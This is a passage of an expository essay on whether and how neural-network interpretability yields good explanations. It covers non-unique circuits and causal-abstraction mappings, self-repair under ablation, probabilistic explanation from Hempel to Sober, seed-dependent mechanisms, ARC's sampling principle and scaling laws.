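As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true circuit figures are probably higher, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that used 70% or more of the network.

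They also trained networks to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly after that. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each. Adding noise to the training inputs made no significant difference to the algorithm-first results. In the circuit-first search, it reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations.

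They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 784-pixel MNIST images. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last layers, which had three units each and a single output, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has any. This shows that the problem can persist in a larger network, but the part they searched was as small as the toy networks. The result doesn't tell us how many circuits a network without such narrow final layers would have.

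Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they add that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales has to show why. That seems fair, because the definitions of a circuit and of IIA don't depend on size. But it would be a mistake to extrapolate their counts, because language models are far larger, which should increase the number of explanations, and do far more tasks, which should reduce it.

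### Do the explanations conflict?

Scientists often have several explanations of one thing because they ask different questions about it or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and come from the same method, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of their explanations are incompatible by this definition, but it is broad, and some of the conflicts are mild.

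The small XOR network above has another explanation with a perfect IIA. In this explanation, the network counts the ones in the input and answers 1 if the count is exactly 1, and the two hidden units together carry the count. This is compatible with the first explanation because the count is *P* + *Q*. Sun and Toneva argue more generally that interpretations can't be unique because they depend on the chosen level of abstraction. By their definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

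Some of the 85 circuits may differ only trivially. If a circuit computes XOR, adding a connection that doesn't change its output gives another perfect circuit. Running a circuit alone means deleting the rest of the network, which doesn't happen in normal use. A perfect circuit therefore shows only that the circuit's part of the network *could* compute XOR by itself. Craver made a similar complaint about flow charts that show how a system might work.

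Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network of the same size. In two of them, one of the circuit's last two hidden neurons, *U*, is 1 when the inputs match, and the other, *V*, is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output is "not *U*" in one interpretation and "*V* and not *U*" in the other.

| Inputs | *U* | *V* | not *U* | *V* and not *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
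| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations differ only in the last row, which no input produces. But an interchange intervention can produce it, by taking *U* from (0, 1) and *V* from (1, 1). Whatever the circuit then outputs, at least one interpretation would fail. So some of the disagreement exists only because the circuit-first search checks interpretations on ordinary inputs. Méloux and colleagues also used interventions to test 56 formulas for XOR in the same network, and only four had valid mappings, which is far fewer than thousands but still more than one.

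This remedy doesn't help with the 159 mappings, which had already held under every swap. Some of them may describe different points on the same path through the network. If one unit passes *P* on to another, we can change the answer by intervening on either. Each mapping is also true if we take it only as a claim about what happens under its own interventions, so the mappings, read this way, can't contradict each other. They conflict when someone adds that this algorithm, in these neurons, is *the* way the network computes XOR.

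### Are prediction and control enough?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which it doesn't matter how many explanations there are, as long as the one we use lets us predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping activations along some direction may change a network's output by activating a dormant pathway, one that has no effect in normal operation. The resulting explanation would be an "interpretability illusion" that misrepresents how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation is still useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once both sides say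 what they want from an explanation.

The problem of rival explanations may not go away, because there are many kinds of control. An engineer who wants to steer the network's answers doesn't need to care whether the pathway was dormant before she used it. But if she deletes that direction to remove an ability, the network may well keep the ability, since it wasn't using the pathway. Every new use of an explanation tests it again, so a demanding pragmatist will reject many of the rivals, but perhaps more than one will survive.

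Multiple realisation seems to provide a better reason to want a unique explanation than understanding does. To say that two networks use different algorithms, we apparently need to know which algorithm each of them uses. As for understanding, Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer a single coherent account, but people may prefer this even when there isn't one.

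If an algorithm passes a test in one network and fails the same test in another, the networks differ in some way that the test detects, even if several other algorithms also fit each network. This comparison works only if the test is strict enough for some algorithms to fail.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted alignment maps almost no algorithm fails. Under five conditions, any algorithm that gives the same answers as a network is a causal abstraction of it:

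- One could in principle number all the possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If a layer's activations are different for every input, they identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from them, whether or not the network computes it. After a swap, the map can produce whatever activations lead to the required output, so the map does the computing and the network serves only as a lookup table.

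The theorem doesn't apply to the small XOR network above because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations. Transformers generally don't have this exemption. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding errors, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs.

They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for indirect-object identification on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. With the most flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, the algorithm fitted *untrained* models perfectly. It also fitted, less closely, the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn the task. The largest model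 began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers had a near-perfect IIA throughout training.

An untrained network doesn't identify indirect objects by any method. If it gets a perfect score, the score can't show how trained networks identify them.

Linear maps made a better test, because their score roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They call the choice a dilemma because linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but without some restriction on the maps the test is uninformative.

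The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, and researchers may not be able to find it. In a task like the one with two pairs of objects, one candidate algorithm just stores the first object and works out the answer from there. Its score stayed near 50% even with flexible maps, apparently because the maps were too small. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map for indirect objects on one set of names, and it scored low on a different set.

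### Putnam's argument and the choice of mappings

In 1988 Putnam raised a similar problem about physical objects. On a simple account of computation, an object runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states in the right order. Suppose a program goes through states A, B and A, while a rock warming in the sun goes through three slightly different physical states. If we define A as "the rock's first state or its third" and B as its second, the rock runs the program. By the same method, any ordinary object runs any program on this account. The argument depends on the same kind of arbitrary "or" that Kim objected to in mental kinds.

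The philosopher David Chalmers replied that an object implements a computation only if it has parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with corresponding causal relations between them. The rock doesn't meet this condition. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, since it compares what would happen under interventions. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument because its mappings also satisfy the causal condition.

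They accept the result. On their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, and they are willing to allow all maps because any map gives us control over the system, at least in principle. But they deny that every true claim that a system implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches. Separately, it computes the whole answer directly from all four objects, so it has no variable for whether the second pair matches. We can still calculate that from its two results, so a suitable map turns the circuit into the natural algorithm. But to change the result for the first pair alone, as the natural algorithm allows, we would have to rewire the circuit in more than one place. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really follow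 the natural algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues think that such intuitions are about good explanation, and that good explanations mostly help us predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child handles shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, she should also be able to handle arrows once she can tell up from down. The group cites work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helps predict how language models behave on variants of a task. For instance, if the task is to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

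They don't propose one restriction for all cases. Linear maps seem reasonable because later parts of a system can easily read information in linear form, and Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do have such encodings, and the right restriction may well depend on the type of system and the task.

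This answer fits the failure on new names, which we should expect if a map has only memorised its training examples. They say less about how to choose between two explanations that predict new cases equally well. They also write that the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were strikingly hard to find, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the algorithm for indirect objects fitted untrained models perfectly.

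Restricting maps to linear ones doesn't remove all the danger either, because linear maps can join causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable the researcher was looking for (*Parasite Features*, 2026). With somewhat more expressive maps, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Despite such a result, the network might still encode the real variable in some other way.

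### Ways to narrow the choice

The most obvious proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't single one out, and they ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one extra node. Training a network to be sparse doesn't seem to help much either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, which also studies small networks on logical tasks, reports only a weak link between sparsity methods and uniqueness. It reports that task complexity is a strong predictor of uniqueness, and that simpler tasks lead to more redundant circuits. This agrees with the fall in the number of explanations when networks had to compute several gates.

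Méloux and colleagues suggest a more complete causal test. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's states, and researchers could leave out a component only if they showed that it had no causal role. This would exclude circuits that succeed only because the researcher has deleted everything else.

Researchers could also intervene on more variables. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws on causal representation learning, a field that studies when data can reveal hidden causal variables. In this field, identifying the variables and their structure typically requires observations under several different interventions. With less evidence, a class of explanations fits equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't determine where a network represents a variable.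 Determining that also requires assigning each variable its own block of the network.

*Position* (2026) more modestly asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, someone who patches a few attention heads may be assuming that these heads include every causal route to the output. Stating this assumption shows other researchers what to check.

These proposals reduce the number of candidate explanations for a trained language model, but none guarantees that only one will remain. They also make the remaining candidates more likely to give the same predictions for new inputs and new interventions.

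### Self-repair and ablation

Ablation can mislead for a different reason, even when there is a definite fact about which component produced an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is *necessary*, but self-repair may preserve a behaviour after the component that was producing it is removed.

Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 1.5 when A is missing. Removing A alone lowers the score by 0.5, removing B alone doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 2. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that A matters little and B not at all. To be safe, she would have to test combinations of heads, and GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has more than 10⁴³ combinations.

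This happens in real models. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, which they saw even in language models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Wang and colleagues had guessed that it caused GPT-2 small's backup heads.

Later work has confirmed the effect but complicated its explanation. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, not just on specially chosen tasks. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from the way a transformer rescales its activations before scoring the next token. Removing one head can make the total smaller, so the rescaling makes every other contribution larger, and the score partly recovers even if no other component compensates for the missing head.

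McGrath and colleagues had also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the leading token. If an ablation weakens that token, these layers lower its score by less, which can also look like repair. The experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, described earlier, support the same conclusion. So there is good evidence that networks compensate for damage, but much weaker evidence that they contain backup components that are otherwise idle.

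Self-repair makes a small ablation effect hard to interpret. A large effect is better evidence that the component matters, but its size still depends on how other components respond and what the researcher replaces the ablated one with. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* therefore treats an ablation result as evidence about the effect of the chosen ablation, not yet as proof that the behaviour has a unique location.

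Researchers can avoid some of this by measuring what a component contributes while the network is running normally. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the name mover heads had a large direct effect on the answer, although ablating them did little harm to performance. Both measurements are correct, because the direct effect shows which heads normally produce the answer and the ablation shows how well the network performs without them.

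## Can a good explanation be probabilistic?

The covering-law model, as described so far, requires the event being explained to follow from a law with certainty. Hempel knew that many sciences have only statistical laws, so he added a second model for them. Philosophers have argued ever since about how probable an explanation must make an event, and whether it must make the event probable at all. Few findings about neural networks hold for every network and every input, so most general explanations of networks, if there are any, will probably be statistical.

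### How probable does the event have to be?

Suppose that Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. We can't deduce his recovery from a law that people who take penicillin *probably* recover. According to Hempel, the law still explains his recovery if the probability is high, because we would then expect him to recover. He called this inductive-statistical explanation. On his account, the law wouldn't explain the recovery if the probability were below 0.5, say.

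The standard counterexample is paresis, a kind of brain damage that syphilis can cause years after the infection. As the philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out in 1959, only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, but most of them never do. If we ask why a patient has paresis, "he had syphilis and nobody treated it" seems a good answer, even though he was unlikely to get it. Hempel replied that syphilis can't be an adequate explanation because paresis so rarely follows it. The answer does explain why this patient got paresis and his uninfected neighbour didn't, though Hempel was right that it doesn't explain why he got it and another untreated patient didn't.

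High probability isn't sufficient either. A man who takes birth control pills is certain not to get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. Salmon (1971) therefore based explanation on statistical relevance, meaning the factors that change the probability of the outcome. In his model, one divides a population into groups until no further division would change that probability, then identifies the individual's group.

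The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with strep. If only penicillin and resistance to it affect the chance of a quick recovery, there are two groups of patients, those who take penicillin for a non-resistant strain and everyone else. Suppose the probability of a quick recovery in the first group is only 0.2. On Salmon's model, these facts still explain why a patient in that group recovered quickly. They would equally have explained a slow recovery. Salmon accepted this, although he knew many people would find it odd.

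Salmon later gave up the idea that statistics alone can explain. If *B* causes both *A* and *C*, the three can be correlated in exactly the same way as if *A* caused *B* and *B* caused *C*. Interpretability researchers face the same problem, which is one reason they ablate components and don't just record which ones are active together.

Peter Railton proposed another account in 1978. On his account, we explain an event by deriving its probability from a theory of the mechanism that produced it, and then adding that the event did happen. For example, physicists can derive from quantum theory how likely a uranium nucleus is to decay within an hour. If the nucleus does decay, this derivation explains it, however small the probability was. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory, there is no further reason why it decayed in this hour and not the next.

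Railton's derivation is deductive, like Hempel's original model, but its conclusion is a probability. Some philosophers conclude that statistical theories explain only probabilities, not single events. That seems too strict in the case of paresis, but with networks, people often want to explain rates anyway.

### Where probability comes from in a network

Railton's account was for processes that involve real chance. A network with the same weights and input computes the same scores every time, apart from small rounding differences. Probability can still enter an explanation of the network's behaviour in at least four ways.

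One is the choice of output. A language model's scores correspond to probabilities for the next token, and the software that runs the model often picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If GPT-2 small makes "Mary" 35 times as probable as "John", and the software chooses only between these two, it will pick "John" about once in 36 times. Railton's account fits this case well. We explain how the network arrived at those odds, then add that the software happened to pick "John". Looking for a broken attention head to explain that particular "John" would be a waste of time, because it resulted from the random draw.

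Probability also comes from variation in the inputs. GPT-2 small, for example, ranks the wrong name above the right one far more often when the sentence mentions Mary an extra time. An error rate therefore depends on both the network and the range of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as a single causal model, in which the network's computation is fixed and all the randomness comes from the inputs.

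Training runs vary too. A recipe that leaves the seed unspecified determines how likely each kind of network is, but not which network a run will produce.

Finally, a researcher may be unsure which explanation is true. If she is 80% confident that a network sorts its input, the 80% describes her evidence, and the network itself may sort every list or none.

Someone might object that all these probabilities only reflect ignorance. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knew the position of every particle and the forces acting on it, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Someone who knew a network's weights, the exact input and the random number used for the draw would be in much the same position. In *Evolutionary Theory and the Reality of Macro Probabilities*, the philosopher Elliott Sober agrees that if you know a system's detailed state, and it gives an event a different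 probability than a coarser description does, you should use the detailed one for prediction. But he denies that this makes the coarser probability subjective.

Sober writes about evolution, but his view seems to hold for neural networks too. GPT-2 small gets the same share of a fixed set of sentences wrong whether or not anyone knows its weights. That share is a good guide to how it will do on the next sentence only if that sentence is chosen in the same way as the others, but whether it is chosen that way is also a fact about the world.

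### Two explanations of a mammogram classifier

In *What is Interpretability?*, a paper on medical AI, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that philosophers' existing models of explanation apply to neural networks. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, since dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. After training on 41,479 mammograms, the network chose the same category as experts for 77% of 8,977 others.

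Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's deductive model to explain a single classification. The premises are every weight, the network's structure, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The classification follows from these premises. They admit that nobody could take in such a long list, but argue that this is a failure of understanding, not of explanation, because a deduction doesn't become less valid when it gets longer.

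They use the inductive-statistical model to explain the network's accuracy. Details of the training procedure serve as the statistical laws, and facts about the training images serve as the particular conditions. Together, these make it probable that the network's answers are accurate.

It's sensible to explain single outputs and rates of success in different ways, but both explanations are less complete than they sound, and Erasmus and colleagues call them sketches. The rule about the most probable category holds because engineers built the network that way, so Cummins would explain the rule by the network's organisation. Erasmus and colleagues also don't state any law connecting this kind of training with 77% agreement. To find one, somebody would have to train many such networks and compare the results. When a hospital started using the network, its agreement with experts in the four categories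 was 90%. The training was the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain both figures.

### Is the general explanation better than the detailed one?

If several mechanisms can produce the same success rate, we could explain that rate by what the mechanisms have in common or by the mechanism at work in each case. Putnam thought the more general explanation was better. In his example, a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across. He held that the sizes and shapes of the peg and holes explain this, and that a description of all the atoms would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all.

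Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining. Saying that the peg fits because it is green would explain nothing, since its colour makes no difference, but its atoms do make a difference because they give it its size and shape. A general explanation has more breadth and a detailed one has more depth. If we already know that both are true, Sober thinks it is a matter of taste which we prefer. When we are still deciding what to believe, the choice is more than a matter of taste, because a theory that unifies many cases will often predict better than a separate theory for each.

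Sober isn't convinced by Fodor's ban on laws with "or" in them either. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C could be rewritten to say that it boils at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. Sober grants that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas the realisers of a mental state work in different ways, but he doesn't see why this difference should stop a list of realisers from appearing in a law. Kim's jade argument offers a reason, since evidence about one realiser may not be evidence about the others.

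Sober's most useful example for networks is about smoking. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. We can explain a smoker's lung cancer by his smoking or by the carcinogen he inhaled, and the two explanations give the cancer different probabilities. The probability given smoking is an average of the probabilities for the two carcinogens, weighted by how common each one is. The carcinogens might also tend to cause different tumours, which respond to different treatments, so an oncologist would want to know which carcinogen the smoker inhaled.

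### Averaging over realisers

The same reasoning applies to any function with several realisers. Let *F* be the function, *E* some behaviour, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on the realisers of *F*. Assume that every system with *F* has exactly one of them. A system with *F* that shows *E* must then do so with *R*₁, or with *R*₂, and so on, and these cases don't overlap, so we can add up their probabilities:

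$$P(E\mid F)=\sum_i P(E \text{ and } R_i\mid F)$$

The probability that a system has *Rᵢ* and also shows *E* is the probability that it has *Rᵢ*, multiplied by the probability that it shows *E* if it does:

$$P(E\mid F)=\sum_i P(E\mid R_i \text{ and } F)\,P(R_i\mid F)$$

Anything that has *Rᵢ* also has *F*, so we can drop the first mention of *F* on the right:

$$P(E\mid F)=\sum_i P(E\mid R_i)\,P(R_i\mid F)$$

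If one system contains two realisers, as GPT-2 small does for detecting repeated names, the combination has to count as a realiser of its own.

Here is an invented example. Two companies train networks to check lists, and every network learns either method A or method B. All of them do well on short lists. On very long lists, networks with method A fail 1% of the time and networks with method B fail 60% of the time. The companies use different training recipes, which produce the two methods in different proportions:

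| | Share with A | Share with B | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60% | 18.7% |
| Second company | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 60% | 48.2% |

Suppose a researcher tests thousands of networks from the first company and reports that list-checking networks fail on 18.7% of long lists. She has made no mistake, but anyone who applies her figure to the second company's networks will expect far too few failures. This is Kim's worry about jade in probabilistic form. The researcher's evidence came from one mixture of mechanisms, and it doesn't carry over to a different mixture. The failure rates for A and B may still hold, though. Someone who knows those rates and the second company's proportions can calculate the 48.2% without testing any more lists.

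For much the same reason, Sober doubts in a footnote that a probability statement about a multiply realised property can be a law, if laws have to hold at all times. Smokers might switch to a brand with the other carcinogen, which would change the probability of cancer given smoking even though the chemistry stayed the same.

The overall rate is also a poor description of any single network, because no network in the example fails 18.7% of the time. The figure is correct for someone who picks one of the first company's networks at random and gives it a long list, but if she keeps using that network, it will fail either much less often or much more often.

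She can learn a lot from a single test result. In a hundred such trials, she should expect 18.7 failures, 18 of them from networks that use method B. If her network fails on the first long list, the probability that it uses B is therefore 18/18.7, or about 96%, and she should expect it to fail on about 58% of further long lists. She can work this out without looking inside the network, but she needs the separate failure rates for A and B, so somebody must first have studied networks whose methods they knew.

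The formula only partly supports Kim. If A and B both failed 20% of the time, the overall rate would be 20% in any mixture, and we could safely extend it to the second company. More generally, the overall rate lies between the lowest and highest rates among the realisers. In the example that range is wide, from 1% to 60%, but if the realisers behave similarly it is narrow, and we needn't know the proportions. If Block is right that realisers can be alike in some properties and not in others, only some rates will carry over from one group of networks to another.

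The failure rate for each realiser depends on the inputs, so it may not hold. Even longer lists, for example, might cause method A to fail more often. Method A might also have two versions with different failure rates, in which case its 1% is an average. Salmon's model requires us to keep dividing cases into groups until no further division changes the failure rates. For a fixed network, each final group would contain either only inputs on which it always fails or only inputs on which it never fails, so no probabilities between 0 and 1 would remain. In practice, researchers have to stop earlier, at groups whose failure rates stay roughly the same in the conditions they care about.

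### What happens across training runs

The invented example assumes that one recipe produces a mixture of mechanisms. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found something very similar in real networks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is the correct rule in English, or by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence.

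Every question in the training data fitted both rules, so Zhao and colleagues tested which rule a network had learned by using sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simple one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A network scores 100% on this test if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the simple one.

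They trained networks from 80 seeds for each version of the recipe. Besides questions, the training data included statements that the networks only had to copy, some of which had a structure that favours the correct rule. When 10% of the statements had this structure, the average score rose from near 0% to about 80%, but some seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Raising the percentage made networks more likely to learn the correct rule, but some learned the simple rule even when all the statements had this structure.

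Both parts of the formula can change here. New training data changes the proportions of networks that follow each rule, and changing the network's size can change which kinds of network occur. When 90% of the statements favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks trained on the same data mostly scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to follow either rule consistently. A rate measured on the large networks would therefore not predict how the small ones behave, even for someone who knew the proportions.

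As with McCoy's copies of BERT, this is multiple realisation only if we ignore the harder test. Zhao and colleagues also inferred the rules from the networks' answers without looking for them inside the networks, so two networks that scored 100% could still have worked differently.

They think such splits help explain "emergent" capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. Some researchers believe these jumps are real, and others blame all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks formed one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded generally grew gradually, but the most common score jumped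 from low to high. Someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the answers on a continuous scale, so all-or-nothing scoring wasn't the only cause of the split.

Average accuracy can fall even while the successful networks improve. This happened in a counting task, where making the networks wider at first lowered the average only because fewer of them succeeded. Looking only for harm to the counting mechanism would have missed this.

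Training a large language model from scratch 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with about half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, 80 times in all. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they didn't answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. This shows that a split can occur in a real language model, but because all 80 copies started with mostly the same weights, the experiment doesn't show how much separately pretrained models would vary.

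### Treating explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to pass by chance, and it hadn't corrected for this. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

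Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, and to test it against what the same method finds in random networks. Let *B* be the number of random networks, and *k* the number of them in which the method scores at least as well as in the real one. The estimated probability of getting such a good score by chance is then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

They tried this on BERT using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative did better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT. But they also did better than guessing on 20 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained network was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers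 of the trained network were statistically distinguishable from the random ones.

With only 20 random networks, this test is not very sensitive. If none of them matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If even one does, *p* is 9.5% and the result is no longer significant. So the result for film reviews doesn't show that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. Méloux and colleagues regard beating a random network as a very low bar.

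They would also like researchers to report how uncertain they are about an explanation. One way to do so is to give each candidate explanation *e* a probability before the experiment, and to update it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(e\mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data}\mid e)\,P(e)$$

Suppose we think two explanations are equally likely. If the observed result had a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other, the probabilities of the explanations become 75% and 25%. But if the result had a probability of 0.9 under both, each explanation stays at 50%, and we could repeat the experiment a thousand times without learning which is right. Non-identifiability would appear in the statistics in this way. For example, the many perfect explanations of one XOR network would keep their initial relative probabilities until someone found a test for which they predicted different results.

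Bayes' rule needs care here because most explanations of networks don't come with probabilities. If an explanation implies that the network will output "Mary" and it outputs "John", the explanation gives the data a probability of zero, and the rule eliminates that explanation for good. To avoid this, we would have to decide how many mistakes to allow a simplified explanation, and the final probabilities would depend on that decision. It is also unclear what they would be probabilities of. Méloux and colleagues deny that a network has a single correct explanation. On their view, the best explanation is whichever answers a chosen set of questions with the least error, so an 80% probability would presumably mean an 80% chance of being best for those questions.

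### Estimating a rate from the network's structure

The usual way to find out how often a network does something is to try it on many inputs. This works badly for rare behaviour. If the true rate is *p* and we try *N* random inputs, the average squared error of our estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a million. Someone who guesses "never" without testing it has a squared error of only *p*². For our estimate to be more accurate than this on average, *N* has to be about a million.

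The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate such rates from a network's structure. For example, the dangerous behaviour might occur only when two internal features are active together, each of which is active on one input in a thousand. If the features are unrelated, both will be active on one input in a million, and we can work this out without seeing it happen. But if the second feature is active half the time when the first is, the rate is one in 2,000, which is 500 times as high. ARC calls such arguments heuristic. They treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, so a new fact about the network can change the estimate.

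ARC has turned this into a general goal, the Matching Sampling Principle. Roughly, every network of a given type, whatever its weights, should have an explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output. The estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling would give in the same time, and the explanation shouldn't be much longer than the list of weights. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on all networks would do much better than sampling on trained ones, because training gives them structure that the method can use.

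Someone could cheat by writing down the correct average and calling it an explanation. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an extra input, chosen at random after the explanation is finished. The explanation has to work for all possible choices, and there can be too many to list an answer for each. ARC also requires the explanation to be mechanistic, meaning that the estimate follows from the network's structure, but it hasn't yet defined this formally. The principle is a research goal, and nobody has shown that it holds for networks in general.

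If ARC succeeds, its explanations will be probabilistic and won't need a law about what all networks with a given capacity have in common. Two networks that do the same task by different mechanisms would each get their own explanation, and only the algorithm that takes the explanations as input would be the same. However, ARC allows an explanation to be as large and as hard to understand as the network itself. Erasmus and colleagues would still count it as an explanation, since they separate explaining from understanding, but it might be no more useful than the weights to someone who wanted to know how the network works.

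## Do regularities in network behaviour explain anything?

ARC's explanations may be as long as a network's list of weights. At the other extreme, some well-known generalisations about networks fit on one line and mention no internal parts. Scaling laws relate a network's error to its size and training, and psychological effects relate its answers to the kind of question it gets. Cummins would classify both as effects, which still need to be explained.

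### What a scaling law predicts

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. To compute it, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the size of the network, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. *L*∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and *A* and *α* are positive numbers that researchers fit to their measurements. The excess loss, the part above the floor, shrinks by the same factor every time *C* doubles. If *α* is 1/3, for example, halving the excess loss takes eight times as much of *C*. A developer can fit the formula to several small networks and estimate how well a large one will do before training it.

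The exponents in scaling laws are less secure than the word "law" suggests. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that they can depend on how researchers prepare the data, and that even the power-law form may be an artefact of how they fit the curve. Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the original analysis of Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, put the exponent for data at 0.28, while a later replication got 0.37. Halving the excess loss takes about 12 times as much text with the first exponent and about 6.5 times as much with the second. Loss is also an average over many kinds of text, so we can't infer from it whether a network can, say, count letters.

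Citing the scaling law to explain why a large network predicts text better than a small one is slightly more useful than citing Balmer's formula to explain hydrogen's red line, because researchers can choose a network's size. Within the range they have tested, they can use the law to work out what the loss would have been at a different size. "Because it's bigger" is therefore a true and informative answer to why one network beats another, but it doesn't explain why size helps, or why it helps by this much.

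### Skills and overlapping features

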